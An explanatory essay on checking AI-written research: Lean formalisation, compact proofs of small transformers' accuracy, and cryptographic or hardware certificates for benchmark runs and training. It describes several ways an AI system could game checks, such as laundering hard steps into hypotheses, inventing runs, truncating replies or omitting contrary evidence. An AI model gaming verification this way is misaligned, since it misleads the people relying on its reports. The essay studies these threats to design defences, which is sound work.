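Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, had AI agents formalise five central theorems from a standard textbook, along with the definitions they need. The theorems describe what happens in statistics as the amount of data grows without limit. Wei and colleagues warn that an agent stuck on a difficult step can add it to the theorem as an extra hypothesis, which they call hypothesis laundering. The file still compiles and contains no placeholder for a missing proof. An agent can also hide the step inside a definition, which they call definition drift.

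An added condition is sometimes legitimate. One of the textbook's definitions requires the integral of a squared error to shrink quickly. Mathlib assigns the value 0 to an integral that does not exist, so in Lean a model with an infinite error could satisfy the requirement. Wei and colleagues therefore added the condition, implicit in the textbook, that the integral exists.

To separate such cases from laundering, an auditor agent checks every hypothesis against the textbook. It accepts a hypothesis that the text states or implies, or that Lean needs for an identifiable technical reason. It removes any other hypothesis by default, but if the theorem seems to need it, a person decides. The auditor also checks that all the hypotheses can be true together. Matching hypotheses to the source relies on an AI's judgement, so it has the weaknesses of other automatic judges, but comparing one hypothesis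 with one passage is easier than judging a whole theorem.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) studies when a coding agent that keeps revising its own work will stop improving. It shows how much of a formal result's content can be in its hypotheses, even when the authors are open about this. The Lean code contains no added axioms and no missing proofs. The basic result is that if quality starts at 0.4 and cannot exceed 1, all future gains add up to at most 0.6, so at most 60 rounds can each gain 0.01 or more.

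The authors had conjectured that picking the best answer from several agents could give a higher quality than the best single agent could ever reach. While formalising this in Lean, they found a counterexample with two agents that each reach a different answer of equal quality. They used Lean mainly to catch invented derivations, since they had drafted much of the paper with AI.

But one theorem in the paper, which bounds how well a combination of agents will do on new tasks, takes the underlying statistical bound as a hypothesis. Proving that bound would have required a large part of learning theory. The assumption is part of the theorem's statement, so it does not appear in Lean's list of axioms. The paper discloses the assumption in an appendix, and its main argument does not use the theorem.

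That main argument also assumes that an agent can extend its abilities by rewriting its tools while the model stays the same, and that the model still sets an upper limit on those abilities. The authors have measured neither, and they write that Lean verifies their algebra but not their modelling.

Another theorem bounds the error of a majority vote among agents whose failures are independent, an assumption that data from Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues contradict. In their experiment, 15 runs of Claude Sonnet each attempted the same 55 programming tasks and failed 14.7 per cent of them on average. If the failures had been independent, a majority of the runs would have failed together on about one task in 1,900, but a majority failed on 8 of the 55. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out the conflict themselves. An AI system rewarded for producing checked theorems would have no reason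 to mention it, and the kernel would accept the proof either way.

### Papers that come with Lean proofs

In *Updates*, the pseudonymous developer gasstationmanager wants Lean proofs to accompany machine learning papers, especially those that AI systems write: "I want to be able to ask it to formalize the theorems in Lean." The developer, who is not a learning theorist, has used AI coding agents to start a library for this purpose. It includes proofs that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, converges under certain conditions and that neural networks can approximate a very broad range of functions.

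The same developer runs a registry of AI-written Lean projects. The registry checks the proofs with Comparator and a similar tool, and human experts can sign off on the statements.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) has links to Lean code in the margin beside its two main theorems. The paper studies tree tensor networks, a simplified relative of neural networks. Training is often pictured as walking downhill on a landscape where height is the model's error, with the risk of getting stuck in a valley that is not the lowest. One theorem is that, under certain conditions, these networks have no such valleys. The other describes the flat places where training can still stall.

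The Lean code mainly covers the first of the two claims in the title. A result by Michael Kearns, which the paper cites, implies that training can still be impractically slow for some targets. No proof in the paper shows whether tree tensor networks resemble the networks people use. The paper presents them as an idealized model worth studying, like a frictionless surface in physics.

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) gives some idea of how many errors such checking might find. It presents a system of AI agents that reviews a paper, proposes repairs and proves the revised results in Lean. Its developers ran it on three of their own papers. In one, 5 of the 7 results did not hold as printed, and in another, 15 of 29 needed some revision. These rates are high, but the sample is tiny, and the developers chose the papers.

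The first of these papers estimates the effect of a treatment during extreme events. A reviewing agent constructed a case within the paper's assumptions where its formula for the effect gives 3/2 but the true value is 3/4. The paper also claimed that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/5) as the sample size n grows. The agent found a case where it shrinks only as n^(−2/15). Ignoring constants, that makes the error about 2.5 times as large as claimed at a sample size of a million. The agents found both problems while reading the ordinary text, before any Lean proof existed. Lean then confirmed the repaired versions.

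The system also had to settle 94 points where the paper was ambiguous or left something unsaid. If it cannot infer the author's meaning, it stops and asks. It usually does not prove results that the paper cites, but adds them to the Lean code as explicit assumptions, which the final report lists. Readers therefore still have to trust the cited papers.

Asking the author what an ambiguous claim means works when the author is honest and wants the paper to be right. When an AI system wrote the paper, the answers come from the same untrusted source as the proofs, and the system could choose whichever meaning is easiest to prove.

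### Proving the accuracy of one network

Theorems about algorithms don't show whether a particular trained network does its job. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how accurate specific networks are by using mechanistic interpretability, working out from a network's weights how it computes its answers.

Their task, Max-of-K, is to output the largest of K numbers. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, each from a different random start. Each input was a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and on average the networks answered 99.92 per cent of sequences correctly.

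With such a small task, one can prove the accuracy by checking all 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million. Sequences of ten numbers would have 64¹⁰ possibilities, more than a billion billion. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. The number of cases is the vocabulary size to the power of the input length, so no increase in computing power will make this method work for real models.

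A shorter proof has two parts. One is a computation that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The recipient reads the argument once and reruns the computation for each network.

To find such computations, the researchers first worked out what the networks do. A transformer uses attention, which weights each input and combines the inputs according to those weights. In these networks, increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, and the network copies the number with the most weight to its output. For the sequence 10, 50, 20, 30, the 50 gets more than 50 billion times the weight of the 30. Even for 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets more than half the total weight.

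This structure removes most of the cases. Besides its largest and last numbers, the example contains 10 and 20. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network is right on every version of the sequence that uses only one of those two, such as 10, 50, 10, 30 and 20, 50, 20, 30, it is also right on the original. The computation then has to cover only triples of numbers, at most 64³ or about 262,000, however long the sequence is. The computation for each triple still grows with the length, but slowly.

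Shorter proofs consider only pairs and assume the worst case for everything else. The researchers built 102 strategies in all, and the table gives average results for some of them.

| Proof | Estimated operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check triples | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, with a simplified attention calculation | 4 million | 67.5% |
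| Check pairs, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging trick keeps the proof from adding together worst cases that cannot happen at the same time. Suppose a network's score is the sum of two parts, A and B, that both depend on the largest number. For one value of that number A is 0 and B is 10, and for another A is 10 and B is 0. The score is always 10, but the lowest A plus the lowest B is 0. If the proof first moves the average of B for each largest number into A, that sum becomes 10. The trick doubled the accuracy that the pair-based proof could guarantee.

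The guarantees are better when the explanation of the network is more accurate. The simplified attention calculation treats each number's weight as depending only on that number's size. Among networks where this was closer to the truth, proofs of the same length gave higher guarantees. An inaccurate explanation weakens the guarantee but cannot make it false, because the proof must allow for everything the explanation leaves out.

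The allowance for what is left out is also the main obstacle. Trained weights contain small irregularities with no known pattern, which Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. These largely cancel in practice, but a proof that doesn't explain the cancellation has to allow for the case where they all have the same sign. For example, 100 random errors of size 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. If such tenfold overestimates compounded across 30 layers, the final bound would be too large by a factor of 10³⁰.

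This happened even in the one-layer networks, which compute attention by multiplying four matrices. Simplifying the product caused little error, but simplifying each matrix separately and assuming the worst about how the errors combined gave a bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. In one family of proofs, a cruder way of bounding the leftover errors reduced the guarantee from 63 per cent of the 16.8 million sequences to fewer than 60 sequences.

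The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, worst-case proofs about large networks may stay out of reach however well AI systems write Lean, because no short proof exists. Gross and colleagues suggest weaker arguments that estimate typical errors instead of worst-case ones. These would be easier to scale but would not be proofs.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared compact proofs with three other ways of explaining networks and judged compact proofs promising. They were concerned that two research groups had given incompatible explanations of the same kind of network, with no agreed way to choose between them. With compact proofs, explanations can be compared by the accuracy each proof can guarantee and by its length. Jaburi had written out one of the proofs in the 2024 paper, so the assessment is not fully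 independent. The paper does not extend the proofs to larger networks.

Proof can also give a weaker accuracy bound than ordinary testing. If one of these networks got 99.92 per cent of 10,000 random sequences right, Hoeffding's inequality would put its true accuracy above 98.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The triple-based proof guarantees only 95.3 per cent, though with certainty. Recipients who can draw the test sequences themselves would usually prefer the test.

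A proof would be worth the effort if it showed that a network never fails, which testing cannot do. The triple-based proof doesn't show this either, because it leaves almost 790,000 sequences without a guarantee. It also depends on definitions of the correct answer and the range of possible inputs, which are easy to write for this task but not for a chatbot.

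## Certifying that an experiment was run and scored as reported

Testing is therefore still the only practical way to measure a large language model's accuracy. Anyone can recheck a proof, but a test score is usually one party's report of what happened on its own computers. Suppose a lab's AI researcher reports that a new model answered 1,640 of 2,000 benchmark questions correctly, a score of 82.0 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 80.3 to 83.7. A certificate for this result would need four links.

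| Link | What it certifies | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The weights, questions, reference answers and code are the ones the lab fixed in advance | Swapping a file after seeing the results |
| Execution | These weights produced these replies to these questions | Invented replies, or replies from another model |
| Scoring | The stated rule marks 1,640 replies as correct | Dropped questions and mistakes in the marking code |
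| Statistics | 1,640 out of 2,000 gives this score and this interval | Errors in the calculation |

Execution is by far the most expensive link.

### A computation that a kernel checked in full

If an experiment is a calculation on whole numbers, a proof assistant's kernel can sometimes certify all of it. A number is powerful if each of its prime factors divides it at least twice, as with 72 = 2³ × 3². The Erdős–Mollin–Walsh conjecture is that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. Mian and Siddique (2026), in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴*, proved in Lean that there is no such triple below 10¹⁴. Their proof has four parts:

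1. A triple n, n + 1, n + 2 must start with an odd number. If n were even, 2 would divide either n or n + 2 only once. It is therefore enough to look for odd powerful numbers that differ by 2.
2. A short Lean program lists the odd powerful numbers in an interval, and a proof establishes that it never misses one.
3. The kernel runs this program on 3,204 intervals that together cover every number up to 10¹⁴. In each it compares the length of the list, and any pairs that differ by 2, with values from a separate Python program.
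4. Only seven pairs turn up, starting with 25 and 27. For each pair the kernel confirms that some prime divides the middle number exactly once, as 2 divides 26.

The kernel checked 3,524 pieces in all, including 320 intervals from an earlier proof up to 10¹², in about 46 hours of processor time. The theorem does not depend on the Python program, because a wrong value would make a check fail. Each successful check is evidence that the Python program works. Other people's searches reach 10²², but a reader has to trust an undocumented program to believe their results.

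Even here, it took care to establish the fourth premise of the general argument, that somebody ran the check and it passed. Mian and Siddique disclose that one of their scripts filtered its log in a way that made a failed check look like a success. They fixed the script and published the full logs. Their automatic tests recheck the general lemmas after every change to the code, but not the 3,524 pieces, which take too long to recheck.

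This method is much too slow for language models. A dense model with 32 billion parameters does about 32 billion multiplications for every token. Even at a million multiplications a second, a kernel would need about nine hours per token, so certifying a benchmark run requires other techniques.

### Commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. A lab that publishes the fingerprints of its weights, questions and code before a run cannot later substitute other files unnoticed.

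The lab can also commit to the questions in a way that lets it reveal them one at a time. It hashes each question, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one is left. With 2,000 questions this takes 11 rounds. To show that a question belongs to the set, the lab reveals the question and 11 other fingerprints, which take up 352 bytes. Anyone can then recompute the final fingerprint and check that it matches the one the lab committed to. The lab needs to add random text to a short secret, such as a multiple-choice answer, before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone could discover the answer by hashing the letters A to D and comparing.

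Hashing the 64 gigabytes of a 32-billion-parameter model takes about a minute at a gigabyte a second. The proof systems described below need a more elaborate commitment to the weights, which takes the largest of these systems about 39 minutes per model.

A commitment to the weights also connects the score to the model that people later use. The report *AViD Workshop 2026* describes considerable interest in proving which version of a model is running, because an outside evaluation is no longer valid if the developer then modifies the model.

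### Running the test again

The simplest way to check that the weights produced the replies is to run the model again. The recipient needs the weights and about as much computing as the original run. But two honest runs often produce different replies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that outputs vary even on the user's own hardware and at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next token.

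The cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. That order can vary with how many other requests the GPU is handling. The difference is usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, which then affects everything after it.

Engineers have written GPU routines that give the same result whatever else is in the batch, but they run about a fifth slower. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, removes rounding differences by converting a model to whole-number arithmetic with fixed rounding rules. His software for running the converted model gives each request exactly the reply it would get if it were alone on the machine. It is as fast as a standard 8-bit version of the model when handling one request at a time, and 79 per cent as fast when handling 32 at once.

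Outsiders cannot rerun a model whose weights are secret. A lab could give the weights to several parties who each run the test, with a procedure for settling disagreements. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that this requires at least one of the parties to be honest.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an area of memory that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or change. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A recipient checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key to learn which program ran, without seeing the model's weights.

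*Attestable Audits* (2025) used Amazon's enclaves to run safety benchmarks on models and sent the results to a public registry. This cost 2.2 times as much as running the models on an ordinary processor without an enclave, and 21.7 times as much as running them on a GPU. Most of the second figure is due to the lack of a GPU. Some GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, now have a secure mode.

The recipient still has to trust the manufacturer. According to Song, that means trusting its signing keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats that the H100's secure mode covers. This is a serious gap if the lab under suspicion has the machine in its own building. Secure hardware is probably good enough against a careless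 lab or a dishonest cloud customer, but weaker against a well-funded lab that wants to cheat.

### How a succinct proof of execution works

Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in the hardware. They extend the idea of testing a matrix product with random vectors. Sable and many similar systems use a procedure called sumcheck, in which a prover convinces a checker that it has added up a huge table correctly, without the checker redoing the sum.

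Take a table with the rows (3, 5) and (2, 7), which sums to 17.

1. The prover sends the row totals, 8 and 9, as the line 8 + X, where X is the row number, 0 or 1. The checker confirms that 8 + 9 = 17.
2. The checker picks a random row number, say 4. No such row exists, but continuing each column in a straight line gives it the entries −1 and 13. By the prover's line, they should sum to 12.
3. The prover sends this row as the line −1 + 14Y, where Y is the column number. The checker confirms that −1 + 13 = 12.
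4. The checker picks a random column, say 2, where the line gives 27. It then checks this one value against the prover's earlier commitment to the table.

If the prover had claimed a total of 18, it would have had to send a different line in step 1, such as 8 + 2X. Two different lines meet in at most one point, here X = 0. Unless the checker happens to pick that point, the prover is left with a false claim about the new row, and the error carries through to the last step, where checking against the commitment reveals it.

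A table with a billion entries needs 30 rounds. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime and take the random numbers from hashes of the prover's messages, so no checker has to be present. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, consists of sums of this kind. Solberg puts the chance that Sable's interactive protocol accepts a false claim at about one in 2¹⁰³.

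### The largest models so far

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) proposed using zkSNARKs to prove benchmark scores and demonstrated the method on small networks. The best systems in 2024 could handle language models with up to 13 billion parameters, taking up to 15 minutes per inference.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Only about 17 billion of these are active for any one token, so the proof takes much less computation than if all of them were active. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. The proofs are zero-knowledge,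 meaning they reveal nothing about the weights.

FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that its protocol is sound. They also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, which agreed with the faster checker used in practice on every test proof. They don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in it cannot make a sound checker accept a false score, but it could leak the model's weights.

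The table estimates the cost of proving 2,000 replies, from the published figures for single requests.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Tokens per question, including the reply | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Time to prove on one GPU | 51 hours | 5 hours |
| Total size of the proofs | 283 GB | 38 GB |
| Time to check on one processor core | 11 hours | 12 hours |
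| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per request, the Sable proofs would cost about $128. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model, so rerunning the model would cost about $3. Sable suits models with public weights, because roughly 19,000 of its proofs would reveal secret weights. Most recipients who could use a Sable proof would therefore do better to rerun the test. Proofs are worth their price mainly when the weights are secret, which requires a system like FlashProve.

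### What a proof of execution leaves to the lab

These proofs concern a whole-number version of the model, which differs slightly from the original. Solberg compared the two versions of Qwen3-32B on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The whole-number version solved 31 problems that the original missed and missed 54 that the original solved, which left it 1.7 points lower. This gap is as large as the margin of error on the 82.0 per cent score, so a certified score for one version is only rough evidence about the other.

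A proof may also leave the lab some choice about the reply. By Solberg's account, FlashProve by default checks only one token, the model's most probable next token. That is enough for a multiple-choice question answered with a single letter. For longer replies, an optional mode checks every token against a looser standard, but a reply that the lab has cut short still passes. If the model wrote "B. No, wait, it must be C" and the right answer was B, the lab could keep only the first letter. Solberg built a competing system, Sable, which does prove that the reply ended where it should.

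If a lab can choose the random seed used for sampling, it can also inflate its score by retrying every failed question until the model happens to get it right. Sable prevents this by deriving the seed partly from a number the client supplies, and using temperature zero also works.

Faster systems check only part of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the prover proves a sample of the model's layers, which allowed one run with a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals those along one path through the network. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to prove the same model's output with a system from 2024. But checking one path can miss tampering elsewhere in the network.

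Song's system checks randomly chosen pieces of an ordinary floating-point run, so it can cover the model a company actually serves. Its default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation or half of the generated tokens. This suits Song's purpose of catching companies that secretly serve a cheaper model, since swapping the model makes nearly everything wrong. But in a benchmark, the final answer may be one token in a reply of several hundred, so a lab could correct that token in every wrong reply and stay far below the threshold. Song states that the guarantee does not cover small changes to the output. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth takes 6.6 times as many samples, and a tenth is still far too high for checking benchmark results.

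### Proofs of training

If a paper reports that a new training method works better, the certificate should cover training as well. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents zero-knowledge proofs of training for models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, proving the part of the computation that the method covers took about 131 seconds for a 512-token sample, and committing to the weights took roughly another half hour. Training a model of that size might involve a trillion tokens, or about two billion such samples. At 131 seconds each, proving the whole run would take about 8,000 years on one machine.

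Proof of learning, which dates from 2021, takes much less computation. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. A checker picks some intervals, repeats the training from the saved weights, and confirms that the result is close to the next saved weights. It can't require an exact match because of rounding.

If there are 10,000 intervals and the checker repeats 100 of them, the check takes 1 per cent of the original computing. If the trainer cheated in 5 per cent of the intervals, the checker would detect it with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. But a trainer could easily fit 2,000 test questions with their answers into one interval, and the checker would then have a 99 per cent chance of missing them.

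### What formally specified scoring would say

If the replies are public, anyone can redo the scoring in seconds, so a proof that the lab's code is correct adds little. What helps is a short formal specification that a reader can check more easily than the code. For the benchmark it would have four conditions:

- The marked list contains exactly one reply to each of the 2,000 committed questions.
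- A fixed rule extracts an answer from every reply, and a reply with no answer counts as wrong.
- A reply is correct exactly when its answer equals the reference answer, after stated conversions such as 1/2 to 0.5.
- The score is the number of correct replies divided by 2,000.

The last condition is worth stating because a common kind of bug breaks it. If the code cannot find an answer in 50 replies and silently drops them, the score becomes 1,640 out of 1,950, or 84.1 per cent, which is above the top of the reported interval.

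Exact answers are the easiest kind to specify, though someone still has to choose the extraction rule. The scoring code in Solberg's mathematics test reads the first number after a set marker. Reading the last one would give a different result for a reply that corrects itself. Solberg also found that under a tight length limit, the score would mostly have measured how often a model reasoned step by step, since those replies ran out of room before the final number. A specification would record the limit so that readers could judge whether it was sensible.

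When the questions ask for programs, the usual score is the share of programs that pass a set of unit tests. The claim "this program returns these outputs for these inputs" is easy to specify once the language has a precise definition, which Python mostly lacks. The specification should limit the number of steps rather than seconds, so that the score does not depend on the speed of the machine. An incorrect program can still pass the tests, for example by storing the expected outputs. A benchmark could instead require a proof that each program meets a formal specification, but someone would have to write a specification for every question.

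Essays and open-ended advice have no reference answer to compare with, so labs often use a second model as a judge. A proof of execution can show that a particular judge, given a particular prompt, accepted 1,640 replies, but not that the judge was right. If the judge accepted every good reply and a fifth of the bad ones, a score of 82.0 per cent would mean a true rate of 77.5 per cent. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) lists each judgement by a model or a person as a named assumption in the Lean code, so that it appears when a reader asks Lean what a result depends on. This doesn't improve the judge, but it lets a reader see what to test, for example by having people re-mark a random hundred of its verdicts.

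Scoring needs a cryptographic proof when the lab or the benchmark's owner wants to keep the answers secret. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) outlines how to translate a formal condition into arithmetic that such proofs can handle. A true statement becomes zero and a false one becomes a positive number. "Equals" becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. If the accepted answers to a question are 7 and 14, a reply y is correct when (y − 7)² × (y − 14)² = 0. A reply of 8 gives 1 × 36 = 36, so it is wrong.

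### The statistical calculation

The interval in the example comes from the usual formula, 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 2,000), which gives a margin of about 1.7 points. A kernel can check this without computing a square root by confirming that 1.96² × 0.82 × 0.18 / 2,000 lies between 0.0168² and 0.0169².

The formula is an approximation that works well for samples of this size. A lab that wanted an interval proved without approximation could use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a wider one, 79.0 to 85.0. Both calculations assume the questions are independent draws, so near-duplicates among them would make the true margin wider.

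### Leaked, unsuitable and hand-picked questions

The score can be misleading even if all four links hold. If 200 of the questions had leaked into the training data and the model had memorised their answers, it would have answered 1,440 of the 1,800 unseen questions correctly, or 80.0 per cent. A complete proof that the model was trained on a committed data set would let others search that data for the exact questions, but the search could miss reworded copies.

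The certificate also does not show that the questions measure what the lab says they measure. If the correct option in a medical test is usually the longest, a model could score 82.0 per cent with little medical knowledge, and every step of the certificate would still pass the check.

The lab may also have run many tests and reported the best. If the model's true accuracy is 80 per cent and the lab tries twenty different sets of 2,000 questions, the scores would typically miss the true figure by about 0.9 points, and the highest would average about 81.7 per cent. Committing to the questions in advance does not prevent this, because the lab can make twenty commitments and open only the one with the highest score. A public register of every commitment would expose the other nineteen if labs had to use it.

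A better precaution is for someone outside the lab to write or draw the questions after the lab has published the fingerprint of its weights. The lab then cannot have trained on those questions or picked a convenient set, although it may have trained on similar ones. The recipient has to trust whoever wrote the questions, and each new model needs a new set because the lab could have trained it on questions it has already seen.

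## How much machine learning research can be checked

A benchmark score measures performance on a fixed list of questions, and readers still have to trust whoever chose them. Researchers mostly use scores to support broader claims, such as that one training method beats another or that a model is safe to release. Whether people could accept AI research based on checks alone depends on how many of its claims have a strong check and how important the other claims are.

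### Claims and their strongest checks

| Kind of claim | Example | Strongest check | What the recipient still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A training method converges under stated conditions | A proof assistant's kernel | Whether the statement is faithful and the conditions hold |
| Construction with an exact test | A new scheme for multiplying matrices | Running the test | Whether the test captures the goal |
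| Code that meets a specification | A GPU routine computes what its PyTorch definition requires | A proof about the code | Whether the specification is right |
| Record of a run | This model scored 82.0 per cent on these questions | Rerunning it, or a proof of execution | Whether this was a sensible run to do |
| Generalization from experiments | The method also works on other data and larger models | New experiments by someone else | Whether the cases tried resemble the cases that matter |
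| Explanation | The method works because it evens out the updates | Experiments that could refute it | Whether another explanation fits as well |
| Judgement of what is worth doing | This problem deserves a year of work | None until later results arrive | Nearly everything |

A researcher who presents a theorem, a construction, a piece of code or a record can hand over something finite for the recipient to test. A general claim covers models that nobody has trained yet, so the recipient can only collect more evidence about it.

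Researchers can also make almost any result checkable by claiming less. For example, "this optimizer is better" is a generalization, but "this script trains this model to this loss in four minutes on this machine" is a construction that can be tested exactly.

In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) similarly grade AI-assisted results in information theory (the mathematics of communication and data compression). They use one scale for the reasoning in a proof and another for the computations it relies on.

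| Level | Reasoning (A) | Computation (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has checked all of it | The proof does not depend on any |
| 1 | The authors or their collaborators checked it | Ordinary numerical evidence, such as simulations and plots |
| 2 | An independent expert checked it | A rigorous certificate, such as exact arithmetic or an exhaustive search |
| 3 | A proof assistant checked it | A certificate that someone else reproduced or a proof assistant covers |

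A result is only as trustworthy as the weakest part it depends on, so a strong certificate can't make up for unchecked reasoning. Tian and Narayanan discuss a case involving a channel that drops bits at random without marking where. Dimitris Papailiopoulos used AI agents to work out how much information such a channel can carry, to within a hundredth of a bit. The numerical parts have rigorous certificates. But the agents also wrote the argument that connects those numbers to the channel and audited one another's work, and Papailiopoulos said he did not fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan therefore rate the reasoning A-0 and regard the result as provisional.

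That is the only A-0 among the 24 results in their table. A proof assistant checked the reasoning in seven others, and the authors or other experts checked it in seven more. For the remaining nine, the public record doesn't show who checked the reasoning, if anyone did. Tian and Narayanan chose the cases as illustrations, so these are not proportions for the whole field.

Most machine learning experiments would sit at N-1. Another paper in the survey, by Mahdavifar and Beirami, shows how information theorists treat such evidence. The question is which k-bit summary of a string reveals most about a noisy copy of it. For eight bits or more, the paper proves that keeping k of the original bits is not always best. For two to seven bits, a random search found nothing better, and the paper offers only a conjecture that nothing better exists. In a machine learning paper, a search like that would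 often be the main result. A proof of execution could certify that the search took place, but not that the conjecture is true.

### A paper on a new optimizer

Suppose an AI system submits a paper on a new optimizer, a rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters. The paper contains a convergence theorem, a program, training runs, a claim that the optimizer saves training steps, a claim that the saving holds for much larger models, and a reason why.

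The theorem might say that the average excess loss (the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss) after T steps is at most DG/√T. Here D is the distance from the starting parameters w to the best ones, w\*, and G is the largest size a gradient g can have. The theorem also assumes that the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. For plain gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, the proof takes three steps:

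1. A step of size η changes the squared distance to w\* by −2η g·(w − w\*) + η²|g|².
2. Because the loss is convex, g·(w − w\*) is at least the excess loss. Each step therefore shrinks the squared distance by at least 2η times the excess loss, less η²G².
3. The squared distance starts at D² and cannot fall below zero, so the excess losses over T steps add up to at most (D² + Tη²G²)/2η. Dividing by T and setting η = D/(G√T) gives DG/√T.

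With D = 10 and G = 1, the bound is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after a million. Lean can check this, but the theorem assumes a convex loss, and the loss of a neural network is not convex. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, so a smaller bound than another optimizer's would not show that the new optimizer is faster.

The history of Adam, the most widely used optimizer of the past decade, suggests that a convergence theorem can matter little in practice. The convergence proof in the original paper had an error. In 2018 Reddi, Kale and Kumar pointed it out and gave a simple convex problem on which Adam does not converge to the best answer. A kernel would have caught the mistake, but people kept using Adam because it trained networks well.

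The program has a short specification, the update formula, and a proof like LARK's could show that the GPU code follows it in exact arithmetic. Comparing the code with a slow reference version on random inputs would take much less work and would probably be enough for a formula of a few lines.

The training runs are records, and if the models are small, the recipient can rerun some of them and check that the results closely match. Suppose the paper reports twenty runs and the AI system invented four. Rerunning eight at random would expose at least one invented run about 90 per cent of the time.

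Checking the claim about saving steps takes more than honest records. Suppose the new optimizer reaches the target loss in 8,900 steps and Adam takes 10,000, but the two are equally good and a change of settings typically moves the step count by about 500 either way. If the researcher tried 50 settings for the new optimizer and only one for Adam, the best of the 50 would on average be about 1,100 steps ahead by luck. Every run would be genuine, but the paper would report an 11 per cent saving that does not exist. Someone else can check the claim by repeating the comparison with fresh random seeds and the same number of tries for each optimizer.

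A public contest can help check whether baselines are well tuned. In the NanoGPT Speedrun, entrants compete to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. A carelessly tuned baseline does not last long, because a rival can tune it and take the record. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used a constrained version of the contest to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The contest replaces a general claim with a specific training procedure that can be tested exactly, though only for one small model.

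For larger models, the paper has to extrapolate. Suppose the saving is 11 per cent at 100 million parameters, 9 per cent at a billion and 7 per cent at 10 billion. A straight line on a logarithmic scale of model size predicts 3 per cent at a trillion. If each figure is uncertain by two percentage points, a constant saving of 9 per cent also fits, and so does a curve that falls below zero before a trillion. Lean can check the arithmetic of each fit but can't determine which is correct.

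The decisive test of a claim about a trillion-parameter model is to train that model, but the claim was supposed to help a lab decide whether to spend the money. A cheaper, partial test is for the researcher to publish a prediction for a size they haven't tried and let an outsider train a model of that size. Small-scale results sometimes hold for larger models. The optimizer Muon came out of the NanoGPT Speedrun in 2024, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that, after two changes, it also saved a great deal of computing on much larger models.

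Finally, the paper says that the optimizer works because it makes updates about equally large in every direction. A researcher can test this by switching off that feature and training again. If the saving remains, the explanation is wrong. If the saving disappears, the explanation gains support, but switching off the feature may also have changed the overall size of the updates, which could explain the result instead. Ruling that out takes another experiment, and nobody can be sure they have thought of every other explanation. Compact proofs can score an explanation by the accuracy it helps to guarantee, but so far only for tiny networks.

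A lab would read this paper to decide whether to use the optimizer for its next large model. By Tian and Narayanan's rule, the paper's grade for that purpose is the grade of its extrapolation, even if the theorem, the code and all twenty runs come with certificates. The certificates would still save time, because a reviewer could skip checking for bugs and invented data and look only at the settings and the scaling.

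### Estimates of the checkable share

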